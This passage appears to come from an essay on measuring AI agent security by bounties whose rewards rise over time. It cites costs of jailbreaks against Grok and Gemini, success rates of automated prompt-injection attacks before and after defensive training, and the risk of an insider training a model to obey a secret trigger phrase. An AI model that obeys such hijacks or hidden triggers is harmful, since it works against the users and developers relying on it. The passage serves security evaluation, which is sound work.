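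The estimates also depend on the attacker's method. Without the eight-question screen, the Grok jailbreak would cost $719 instead of $102. On Gemini, 231 of 500 candidates worked when experts chose how to combine techniques, compared with 18 of 1,000 random combinations, so the experts' success rate was about 26 times as high. Timm and colleagues warn that their prices assume access to FAR.AI's tools, so the figures are more useful for ranking models than as absolute costs.

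Prompt injection tests can supply one input to such an estimate, the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker make up to 800 attempts at each task. It hijacked an undefended open model in 81.3% of tasks and the same model in 8.8% after their defensive training. The attacker knew the user's request and the data the agent read, which a real attacker often wouldn't know. Because the attack on the trained model succeeded in a few tasks and failed in most, a single price for a hijack would hide large differences between tasks.

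Laboratory estimates are cheaper to produce than a bounty and easier to repeat, but they cover only the methods the testers thought of. A bounty also attracts people with other ideas. Using both on the same fixed version of an agent would show how much the laboratory tests miss.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious objection is expense. Ozment estimates the budget for a reward that rises by a fixed sum each day by multiplying the daily rise by the length of the program, then adding the starting reward for each expected claim. A reward that starts at $1,000, rises by $500 a day and runs for 38 days would cost at most $29,000 if ten people claimed it. That is less than the contest's prize pool, though the figure leaves out staff and computing costs.

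To show that a hijack costs $1 million, a developer needs someone ready to pay a reward of about that much. Lie and Satyanarayanan propose that each developer pay a fee smaller than the reward and that the organizer carry the remaining risk, as an insurer does. A developer with less money could offer a smaller reward for a longer period, but they admit that nobody knows how much extra time makes up for a smaller reward. A product that survives ten months is probably not ten times as secure as one that survives one month.

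Testers could also collude by agreeing to wait for a higher reward. Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret, so that a group can't be sure it includes everyone. If a member breaks the agreement under a pseudonym, the others don't know whom to punish. Collusion with an insider is a bigger danger. Lie and Satyanarayanan describe a vendor who hides a trapdoor in a product and splits the reward with someone who pretends to find it. They would cap the rewards for vendors without a good record. The risk may be worse for AI agents, because an engineer could train a model to obey a secret phrase, and auditors couldn't find this trapdoor by reading code.

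Even without an agreement, someone who has a working hijack may hold it back until the reward rises. Ozment expects people to report early for fear that a rival will report the same flaw first. That fear is weaker if flaws are scattered at random, as the security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued, and an agent may fall for so many wordings that two people rarely find the same one. But in this design any successful hijack resets the reward, so a rival with a different wording can still reset it first.

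The organizer of an AI bounty could also remove the benefit of waiting if testers work through its servers. In the contest, participants tried attacks and saw the agent's responses before deciding which to submit for judging. An organizer that logs these attempts could pay the reward as it stood when the hijack first worked. Testers could get around this by developing the attack on their own copy of the agent, if the developer sells access to the same version.

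Neither remedy helps much if there are very few skilled testers, which may be the case, since four people found most of the contest's widely effective attacks. If one person can hijack an agent for $1,000 and the next cheapest tester needs $15,000, the first can wait until the reward is close to $15,000. The published price would then be close to the second person's cost, and a criminal who hired the first could pay far less.
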